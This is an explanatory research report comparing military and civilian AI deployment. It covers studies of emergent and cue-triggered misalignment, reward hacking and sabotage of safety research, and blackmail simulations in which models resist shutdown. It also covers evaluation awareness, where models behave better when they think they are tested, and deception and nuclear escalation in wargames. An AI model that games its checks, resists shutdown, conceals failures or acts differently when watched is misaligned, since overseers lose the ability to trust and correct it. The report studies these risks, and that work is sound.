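Some military acts cannot be undone. In Apollo's email example, the designers could easily replace deletion with archiving, which can be undone, but nobody can make an air strike reversible. A person can approve each strike, but that helps only if they have the time and information to disagree.

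Harm can also grow without any malfunction. According to Sullivan, Israeli AI tools raised the number of targets the army identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Because the law weighs expected civilian harm strike by strike, he argues, a much longer target list could lead to many more civilian deaths even if every strike were lawful. How well the tools performed is disputed. They were targeting tools, not general-purpose chatbots, so the example is evidence about the deployment setting rather than shared weights.

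Secrecy may be the most important difference. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, a judge notices, and people can sue over a discriminatory hiring tool. In war, nobody may ever establish who was in a building that was hit. Classification keeps most outside experts from the data, and the state secrets privilege can shield a system from scrutiny in court. Khlaaf and Myers West add that AI companies keep secrets too, so both military and commercial secrecy can cover the same system. This makes it hard to test whether military and civilian failures differ at all, because outsiders would probably not find out if the intelligence unit's assistant had the same fault as the bank's agent.

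Sullivan also argues that civilian organisations adopt AI slowly because they bear the consequences of their own mistakes, whereas the consequences of military mistakes fall on taxpayers and on civilians in war zones. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers, which protected it from the failure of any one of them. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because his main civilian example, health care, may be unusually cautious, and the coding agent that wiped a production database was doing civilian work.

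War might also affect which models an army uses. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that conflicts without a clash between great powers make people more likely to deploy misaligned systems, or to give them risky affordances in settings where mistakes are hard to detect. The paper gives no probabilities, and by its own account the evidence is thinner than for the other dangers it covers. If the hypothesis is right, the risks from the setting and the weights are linked, because the armies with the weakest oversight would also tend to have the worst-aligned models.

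### What the restrictions cost

Restrictions make a system less useful, as Stix and colleagues concede. The Pentagon official who complained in September about being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil wanted the kind of access that the group thinks an organisation should have to justify first. The group expects economic and strategic pressure to lead organisations to grant such access more often as models improve. It thinks this will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability" (see "How disposition and deployment combine into risk").

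The group also accepts that more advanced systems may persuade people to lift the restrictions, or get around them in ways nobody can currently foresee. This is close to the claim that a capable enough model gets past any boundary, so the two sides disagree partly about how soon that will happen. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues thought restrictions would probably work for the near future. But the Pentagon has told its staff to hurry, which makes them more likely to leave gaps like those in Anthropic's incidents, even if a well-built barrier would hold.

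## Whether a model behaves the same way in every setting

The intelligence unit can learn from the bank's experience with a model only if the model would behave in much the same way in both places. The weights view and the deployment view disagree about whether it would. Experiments since early 2025 suggest that every copy of a model can have a tendency that appears in only some deployments.

### Constant and conditional dispositions

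A model with a constant disposition acts on it in every setting. For example, it might report every job as finished, whoever is asking. A conditional disposition affects the model's behavior only in some settings, such as when a model exaggerates threats only if its instructions mention an enemy.

Suppose some feature of the input, the cue, sets off a conditional disposition. Let q₁ be the chance that the model misbehaves on a task with the cue, q₀ the chance on a task without it, and c the share of a customer's tasks that contain the cue. Then:

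misbehaviour rate = c × q₁ + (1 − c) × q₀

If the disposition is constant, the model fails as often with the cue as without it (q₁ = q₀), so every customer sees the same failure rate, whatever share c of its tasks contain the cue. If the disposition is conditional, customers using identical weights can see very different rates, because training sets q₁ and q₀ while each customer's work sets c. For example, if q₁ is 20% and q₀ is zero, the model fails on one in five tasks for a customer whose tasks always contain the cue and on none for a customer whose tasks never do.

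The cue that changes a model's behavior could be a phrase in the system prompt, the format of a request, the presence of certain tools, or a sign that the situation is only a test. The developer may not know the cue exists.

### Training a model to write insecure code

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each answer in the fine-tuning data contained a security hole that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. When the researchers then asked the model ordinary open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the fine-tuning data contained only code. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad task is called emergent misalignment.

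The group also trained one model on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with users in the training data asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became misaligned. The researchers therefore suspected that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

Another result from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, bears more directly on the bank and the intelligence unit. When the researchers rephrased their questions to look like coding tasks, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65%, although the weights were the same. So this model had some tendency to give misaligned answers under either phrasing, and a larger additional tendency that appeared when the questions looked like coding tasks.

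### Why narrow training spreads

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model had already learned. Pre-training on huge amounts of fiction and argument teaches a model to write like many kinds of people, including villains. Secretly planting security holes is something a villain would do, so training a model to do it also makes the model more likely to express a villain's views on other subjects.

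Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They showed that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused emergent misalignment, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable idea. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, selected 1,000 whose activity had grown, and strengthened each one in the original model. Strengthening the feature with the largest effect on misalignment, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

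Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, these models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, against at most 0.4% after training on good advice. When the researchers strengthened a single feature in one model, it gave misaligned answers 62% of the time, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour followed.

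The explanation is still incomplete. Only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues flagged as suspicious could cause misalignment when strengthened. The group also searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs a model generated from the same content did. The form of the training text apparently matters as well as its subject, which makes it more plausible that even a formatting instruction could be a cue.

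If the persona explanation is right, the villainous persona is present in the base model before any customer gets a copy, but the input affects how strongly the model expresses it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that misalignment after narrow training was broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. A developer might one day use this to estimate which settings are most vulnerable, though the group describes only "potential signals" in part of this work.

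### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Wang and colleagues found that 200 examples of good behaviour fully suppressed emergent misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. To find out whether repairs of this kind remove the misalignment or only hide it, Dubiński and colleagues tested several models with and without cues from their bad training data.

For one test, researchers wrote thousands of recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were harmless. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In the insecure-code tests, the cue for misaligned answers was a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string.

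| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
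| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Some rows are much more worrying than others. Training on ten thousand good answers after the bad training left very little misalignment, even with the cue. Mixing good and bad data, which is closer to how bad examples would slip into a real training set, left far more. The teaching result partly revises the original experiment, since the model that had seemed safe became misaligned when the questions resembled its training data. This effect also depends on the model, since GPT-4o barely showed it.

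The cue doesn't have to resemble the bad data in any way a person would notice. The group also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, so that the model does not generalise from it. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that normally leads it to claim to be Hitler, with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The model then rarely made the claim without a system prompt, but often did when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the trained models but led others to make the claim up to 90% of the time.

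Each operator writes its own system prompt, so a harmless sentence in the intelligence unit's prompt could trigger behaviour that the bank's prompt never does. The experiments show that a model can give clean results on standard questions and still have a serious fault that appears only under certain conditions. They do not show how often this happens in commercial models, because they used small-scale fine-tuning that deliberately introduced bad behaviour, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better.

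### Reward hacking in realistic training

Developers train models to pass automated checks, and a model may find a way to pass without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model might make a program exit before its tests run, so that no test can fail.

In a study published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train variants of Claude Sonnet 4 in coding environments they knew could be cheated, and gave the models information about how to cheat. The models learned to cheat and also became misaligned more broadly. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research.

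Dubiński and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but on tests in which the model worked as an agent, 70% of the original misalignment remained in the worst case. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

Given this result, the bank's coding agent would be more exposed to the fault than the intelligence unit's assistant, which works much like a chat, although people usually assume the unit has more reason to worry. If the unit later turned its assistant into an agent, the assistant's good record would be weak evidence of how the agent would behave.

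Inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's study, and the company has begun using it to train its commercial models. Anthropic uses it in the riskiest settings, according to its Opus 4.6 risk report. Dubiński and colleagues found some support for this approach. Inoculation left less conditional misalignment when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning, and Anthropic's training includes both. In one comparison, the rate under the original inoculation prompt was 11.6% after training on the model's own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's.

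Independent work broadly confirms the link between cheating and misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered so that correct solutions would fail. Only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and an inoculation prompt prevented the effect. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so its reliability across models is uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

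Jose and Stastny also tried to change what the model believed about cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking and defended that opinion in debate. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 against their 0.25 to 0.36 on an average of ten measures. An organisation therefore can't rely on interviewing a model to learn how it will behave after further training.

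The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that more severe forms of this problem, such as a model concealing its intentions, can survive later safety training. In the Anthropic experiment, the misalignment survived mainly in settings that the later training had not covered, which makes the warning narrower and more useful.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known tests of models as agents are the blackmail simulations that Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. The model has a business goal and control of a fictional company's email. From the messages, it learns that an executive intends to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to use the affair to prevent the shutdown.

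In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Since the models came from five developers, no single company's mistake in training explains the result. Giving Claude rules, including one against using people's private affairs as leverage, only reduced its rate to 37%.

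These high figures do not predict how often a model will blackmail an employer, because the researchers built a situation in which blackmail was the obvious way to avoid replacement and removed most of the alternatives. Anthropic now cites the scenario as an example of information that can trigger context-dependent misalignment. In the formula above, the tests measure q₁ for one extreme cue, and c is close to zero for almost every real customer.

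Later tests of newer models also suggest that the setting matters. In Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was comparable to that of the best recent models. Sabotage for moral reasons was extremely rare but did happen. When Anthropic instructed the model to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly in a simulation with several agents, it was more willing to manipulate or deceive the other agents than earlier models from Anthropic and its competitors had been. Vending-Bench 2, which tests how well a model runs a simulated vending business, also revealed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic had not expected from its main alignment assessment.

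Military and commercial organisations both give instructions to put an objective above almost everything else, although they usually do not mean them literally. If such instructions trigger a behaviour, whether the user is a bank or an army is a poor guide to where that behaviour will appear. "How military framing changes a model's stated values and choices" examines whether military role prompts have an effect of their own.

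Outside researchers now reuse the blackmail scenario in modified forms. In Jose and Stastny's version, the model can blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. In a companion test, it can frame a colleague for a financial violation to expand its own role. Training on the invented documents made the model somewhat misaligned in the first test, even before it had learned to cheat, but not in the second, so an evaluator who ran only the second test would have missed the misalignment.

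### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The test can then act as the cue for a conditional disposition, so evaluation awareness affects how to interpret every result above in which a developer reports good behaviour.

Lynch and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4 behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested by asking it to consider first whether a blackmail scenario was a test or real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. If a model usually recognises tests and behaves better in them, a laboratory could record the lower rate while customers face one more than eight times as high.

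The experiment doesn't prove this worrying interpretation. It didn't randomly assign whether the model believed the scenario was real, and a model's statement that something is real may not match what drives its choice. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, if it takes the scenario for a story in which someone is expected to commit blackmail. An artificial test may therefore exaggerate the danger as well as hide it.

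Anthropic calls a model's awareness of being tested the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. To reduce this awareness, it suppressed internal features that might make the model believe it was in a test, and ran most of its important tests both with and without this change. It also discarded unrealistic messages from simulated users and used the same system prompt and tools that its own staff use for coding. Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about being tested about as often as its predecessor. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had a moderate effect on behaviour, mainly on the model's willingness to help with harmful requests, and did not think it was hiding important problems.

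Part of Anthropic's confidence comes from real use, including its own staff's work and conversations that some customers chose to share. This evidence helps address evaluation awareness because the model is not being tested, but it probably includes little or no work on classified networks.

Anthropic has also checked its methods on models with faults it introduced deliberately. An automated auditor found 7 of 10 planted quirks without human help and flagged all four reward-hacking variants. These models were weaker than Opus 4.6 and might be easier to catch. Anthropic also spent several person-weeks examining the internal workings of Opus 4.6. It thinks this would probably have revealed a misaligned goal that was active in many contexts, but does not think it would have revealed one that was inactive in the contexts it studied.

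### What a clean record at the bank shows

Suppose the bank checks all 30,000 tasks its agent completes and finds no concealed failures. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, after n independent trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. The bank can therefore be fairly sure that its own rate is below one in 10,000.

This is strong evidence against the model having a constant tendency to hide failures. If it hid even 1% of its failures wherever it worked, and the bank's tasks had given it thousands to hide, the bank would almost certainly have noticed. The intelligence unit can reasonably rely on this limited conclusion.

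For a conditional disposition, the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the bank's tasks contained the cue. If one task in 1,000 contained it, the bank has tested the disposition only about 30 times, and 30 clean results are compatible with a q₁ as high as 3/30, or 10%. If every question to the intelligence unit's assistant contains the cue, the assistant might then mislead analysts in one answer in ten despite the bank's clean record. If none of the bank's tasks contained the cue, the record puts no limit on q₁.

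How much the unit can learn from the bank's experience depends on how far their work overlaps. If the model hides failures whenever a tool returns an error, both customers encounter the cue, because the bank's tests fail and the unit's records sometimes do not load. The bank's experience is then probably the best evidence the unit can get. If the cue is a classification marking or the format of an intelligence report, the bank's experience is almost no use. When the model hides a failure at the bank, the unit should check for the same fault, but it may not affect the unit's work, since the model may hide failures only in tasks that involve code.

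A model that behaves the same way for every customer can still cause trouble for only one of them. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on behaviour that was right in its original context. On privacy questions in a context where the same behaviour was wrong, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. On gender equality questions, it rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. On physical safety questions, the increases were much smaller for some models, whose rates were already high.

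A model might, for instance, learn to leave names out of its summaries, which would protect the bank's customers. The same habit would be harmful to an analyst trying to identify the sender of a threat. The bank could accurately report a perfect record, since the model would be doing what the bank wanted. "Whether a model tuned for the military is still the same model" considers the opposite case, in which data from military or surveillance work changes the model itself.

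### An experiment to settle the question

The developer and its two customers could test this by giving one set of weights matched pairs of tasks, much as Dubiński and colleagues did with road trips and fishing trips. One task in each pair would look like the bank's work and the other like the intelligence unit's. In every task, a file would fail to load, and an honest answer would have to mention it. Both tasks would offer the same tools, so that any difference in behavior came from the setting and not from what the model could do.

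Cleared staff would run the unit's version on the classified network, using the unit's real system prompt and report formats, and would release only the number of concealed failures. Both customers would mix the test tasks into ordinary work so that the model is less likely to recognize the test. They would also include a model with a planted fault that appears only with the unit's report format. If the experiment missed that fault, finding no others would be weak evidence that none exist.

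The experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose the model conceals 1% of failures in the bank's version and 3% in the unit's. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks in each version is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 770

Detecting much rarer failures would take many more tasks. If the two rates were close, the bank's record on this fault would be good evidence about the unit. If they differed, the researchers could move one feature at a time from the unit's version to the bank's, first the system prompt and then the report format, until the rate changed. Each customer could then count how often that feature appears in its own work.

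## How military framing changes a model's stated values and choices

The system prompt is the easiest difference between the bank and the intelligence unit to change. The unit could rewrite it in an afternoon without touching the weights. It is less clear how military wording affects a model, because most of the evidence comes from simulated crises in which a model advises or leads a country. Researchers change a few words of the prompt and see whether the model becomes more willing to threaten or attack.

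### What an operator can change with a system prompt

The system prompt is part of the model's input, so an operator who edits it changes the probability of every token in the answer while the weights stay the same. Post-training strengthens this effect by teaching the model to take on the role the prompt describes. A prompt that calls the model a naval planner makes it more likely to write like one, and probably to share some of a naval planner's priorities.

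The prompt can also affect refusals. A question about disabling a radar looks alarming from an anonymous member of the public but routine from an air force planner, and the system prompt may be the model's only evidence about who is asking. Published work doesn't show clearly how much difference this makes. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, left Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro out of his experiments because it often declined to make decisions in military scenarios. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, told each of eight models that it was "an advisor on nuclear decision-making" and recorded only six refusals in about 380,000 answers. Their models and questions differed from Payne's, so the adviser role may have had little effect on the refusal rate.

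OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that tell their models to give operators this kind of influence. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules above the operator's instructions, and the operator's above the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares the operator to a fairly trusted employer. It says Claude should follow the operator's reasonable instructions even without a stated reason, but with more caution as the possible harm grows. Both documents set limits that no operator can lift, for instance on help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

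A model that plays a military adviser is therefore doing what its developer intended, and a change in its tone or willingness is not a fault in itself. But rules about whom to obey leave many choices open, such as how much risk an adviser should recommend in a border crisis, and the experiments mostly measure these choices.

### Early wargames and two ways to calm them

Much of the later work responds to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024). Rivera and colleagues put eight copies of one model in charge of eight invented countries and simulated 14 days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran the experiment with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0.

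All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. This suggests that the weights considerably affected how the models played. These models are now several generations old.

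Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of this wargame to test whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They used one small open model, Mistral-7B, because its limited safety training should make it hard to restrain. They ran ten simulations for each setting.

One setting was the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, then:

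pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near zero. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.96, and lowering it to 0.01 cut the score to 3.33.

Elbaum and Panter also added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Telling the model to think about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking an opponent lowered the score to 4.61, and telling it to think about de-escalation lowered it to 2.76. Nuclear actions fell from 0.08 per country per simulation to zero. That drop may overstate the effect, because 0.08 is only about six nuclear actions across all ten simulations, and those may have come from a few runs.

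They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results support the deployment view, since the same weights produced less than half the escalation after a small change to the instructions. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. The most effective prompt also asked for de-escalation, so it mainly showed that the model follows instructions. An operator who asked for bold options would presumably get them.

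### The same gamble in civilian and military stories

Payne, who works at King's College London, compared civilian and military stories more directly. He was testing prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In each story, five models chose between a certain, a moderate and a risky option with the same expected value:

1 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

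The civilian stories were about a business merger, a career change and the last two minutes of a championship game. The military and diplomatic ones were about a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a trade route. Payne wrote each story once as a chance to gain something and once as a threat of loss, and ran each version 25 times per model.

In the English geopolitical stories, the models chose the riskiest option, "escalate", once in more than 700 decisions. In stories where their team was losing the championship, they chose the equivalent option 85.6% of the time. Payne's explanation is that words like "crisis" and "diplomacy" evoke a responsible statesman, which makes the models less likely to take risks.

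This comparison is much weaker than it looks. In the merger story, the models never chose the riskiest option. In the career story, they never chose it when facing a loss and chose it only 4.8% of the time when facing a gain. The geopolitical results are therefore similar to the business ones, and the championship is the exception. The options in the championship story are also only nominally equal. The team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, and GPT-4o explained that a guaranteed half-point was unlikely to change the outcome. Because the story changed the value of the gamble, the experiment can't isolate the effect of military language.

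The comparisons within the geopolitical stories are more useful. In the border dispute, the models chose the moderate option, "match", 74.8% of the time when the story was about a loss and 32.5% when it was about a gain. In the trade story, they usually negotiated either way. Payne also ran the border dispute in French, and the models chose to escalate in 6.4% of the loss versions and 3.3% of the gain versions, whereas they never did in English. Only 12 decisions in French were escalations, but they raise the possibility that an army's working language affects the advice it gets.

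When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical symbols, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 rated the options as equal every time, so their risk preferences had come from the stories.

### Nuclear choices under added pressure

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the data company Scale AI, ran a much larger test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options, from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons. The group asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time, because models can favour certain positions in a list.

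One version of each escalation scenario included two extra sentences, one saying that the situation threatened the country's survival and the other that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. The country the model was advising also varied. The table gives the percentage of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons.

| Model | No added sentences | With added sentences | Advising the United States | Advising North Korea |
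|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8 | 24.0 | 12.5 | 39.0 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13.2 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 33.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 12.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 9.8 | 30.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.3 | 9.8 | 5.5 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 12.1 | 33.2 |

The added sentences had a statistically significant effect on DeepSeek, GPT and GLM. Claude's rate rose slightly, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Llama's rate fell slightly. Nearly all the answers in the table are threats, since every model chose actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

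Both sides can cite this result. An operator's wording changed what three models recommended, as the deployment view predicts. But the same sentences changed DeepSeek's rate by eight points and Gemini's by none, and the models differ in their weights. In the formula for conditional dispositions in the previous section, these sentences are the cue. If half of an army's questions contained them, DeepSeek would recommend a nuclear threat or strike about 20% of the time and Claude about 10%. Most of that gap exists without the sentences, so an army's choice of model would matter more than whether it used them.

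The country being advised had a larger effect than the added sentences. Across all eight models, the rate was 31.1% for North Korea and 9.6% for the United States. This difference is not necessarily an error. Jensen and colleagues point out that some states, such as Pakistan, threaten early nuclear use as a matter of policy, and a good adviser would know that. In a smaller sample they read by hand, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A model can treat two armies differently because its answers reflect their actual policies, because its training data portrays one as reckless, or both, and the benchmark cannot separate these explanations.

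Individual answers were also unreliable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. DeepSeek's runs agreed on 25%, and 78% of its nuclear answers were to questions that it answered without nuclear weapons in another run. Much of its high rate of nuclear answers therefore reflects inconsistency more than a steady preference for nuclear threats. This inconsistency does not depend on framing, and an official would have to ask the same question several times to detect it.

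Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

Every model in the benchmark received the same system prompt, so the experiment varied the situation and the country but not the operator. Jensen and colleagues say that a product with its own prompts, documents and tools may behave differently and needs its own evaluation.

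### Crisis games with newer models

A game played over many turns can show how a model behaves as a crisis develops, which a single multiple-choice question can't. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the options scores of up to 1,000, which the models never saw.

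GPT-5.2 changed most when the scenario set a deadline. In games without one, the median of its highest scores was 175, roughly the level of nuclear posturing, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, the median rose to 900, above the level at which a player threatens a strategic nuclear strike, and it won six of eight games. Claude's median was about 850 with or without a deadline.

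Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the story, because the deadlines were part of particular scenarios. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, but both times because a rule that simulates accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model in any game chose even a minor concession, although eight of the options were concessions or surrender, and that result is harder to attribute to a single scenario.

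*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes another game with newer models, about a crisis over Greenland. GPT-5.4 escalated in 6.6% of rounds without priming for coercion and in 13.5% with it. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share rose from 6.1% to 7.7%. Both increases were statistically significant, but GPT-5.4's was more than four times as large. The models escalated at nearly the same rate without priming, so a test without it would have shown little difference between them.

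Claude's results in one game are a poor guide to its results in another. Claude Sonnet 4 threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its games against Payne's other players. Sonnet 4.5 was among the less forceful models in the nuclear benchmark, and Opus 4.7 was the least escalatory model in the Greenland game. Differences in training between these versions may explain some of the contrast. The tasks also differed, and Payne's game rewarded players for holding territory against an opponent who was also escalating.

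*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) looked at which targets models chose instead of whether they escalated. All three models in its crisis simulation selected some civilian targets, which violates the law of war's requirement to distinguish civilians from combatants. According to the paper, these results do not predict how models would behave in real operations or after tuning for military use. Even so, all three models made this kind of error, which is a reason to check for it before using such a model to suggest targets.

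### Poor judgement and hidden aims

Payne's games involve a great deal of deception. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at higher levels it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. The game encourages this deception, although it resembles the behaviour that worries people about misalignment. A leader who misleads an enemy is serving their own country, and a model playing that leader is arguably serving its operator. Claude also described its strategy in the reflections Payne collected every turn, so it was not concealing its plan from the person running the game.

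Deception matters for loss of control when a model deceives the people it works for. In the intelligence unit, an assistant might leave out reports that point to a peaceful explanation because it favours a strike, or leave out reports that support a strike because it opposes one. Either would be what Anthropic calls decision sabotage. An assistant that openly recommends a nuclear threat has poor judgement, but the analyst can read the recommendation and reject it.

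Almost all of the text games test judgement in this sense. They give the model a role and a list of options, then record its choice. The set-up gives the model no reason to work against its operator and no way to do so unnoticed. Its choices, whether calm or aggressive, are therefore weak evidence about whether it has hidden aims.

Poor judgement can still do serious damage. If every analyst in an army consults the same model and it leans toward threats whenever somebody mentions national survival, their separate assessments will lean the same way, and their commander may take the agreement as confirmation. People would still formally be in control, because any of them could ignore the model, but they might not know they had a reason to.

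### One sentence about being tested

Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, has run the cleanest experiments on wording. An earlier study of his, *The Prompt War* (2025), gave GPT-4o-mini 640 short descriptions of possible military interventions, 100 times each. The model's support for intervening averaged about 30 out of 100 and depended mostly on domestic support and the chance of victory.

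In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models to act as a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. He set each of five facts about the war, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to low or high, which gave 32 scenarios. Each model rated its willingness to fight ten times per scenario. He then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

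Average willingness to start the war fell from 20.72 to 7.29 out of 100. It fell for all 20 models, by amounts ranging from 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average dropped almost to zero. The chance of success had the largest influence on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 with it. This shift happened mostly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. Relative to the other factors, the weight on civilian victims hardly changed on average.

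The sentence may have made the models recognise a test, a problem covered in the previous section, or may simply have hinted at the desired answer by mentioning human values. Chupilkin does not claim to separate these explanations, and does not accuse any model of faking. Either way, if an assessor's prompt mentions alignment and the operational prompt does not, the assessment could lead a military buyer to think the model considerably less willing to use force than it will be in service.

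Chupilkin's sentence shifted models from 13 developers in the same direction, whereas the sentences added in the nuclear benchmark shifted only some models. The response to Chupilkin's sentence so far seems to be common to current training methods, though its size varied fivefold.

### Changing only the operator

A short search found no study that gives a model the same task and changes only whether its operator is military or civilian. Chupilkin's design is the closest in form because he changed only one line, but that line was about testing, not the operator.

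*Read and Ignore* (2026) offers the closest civilian comparison, testing AI agents with and without a public-service setting while keeping the prompts, models and supporting software the same. Given open-ended instructions, the agents produced something or set themselves a task in 18.7% of runs with the setting and 16.0% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Models that produced more in one condition generally produced more in the other. This is some evidence that a basic tendency, such as how much an agent does unprompted, can survive a change of setting. It is little evidence about willingness to use force, because the study did not ask the agents about that.

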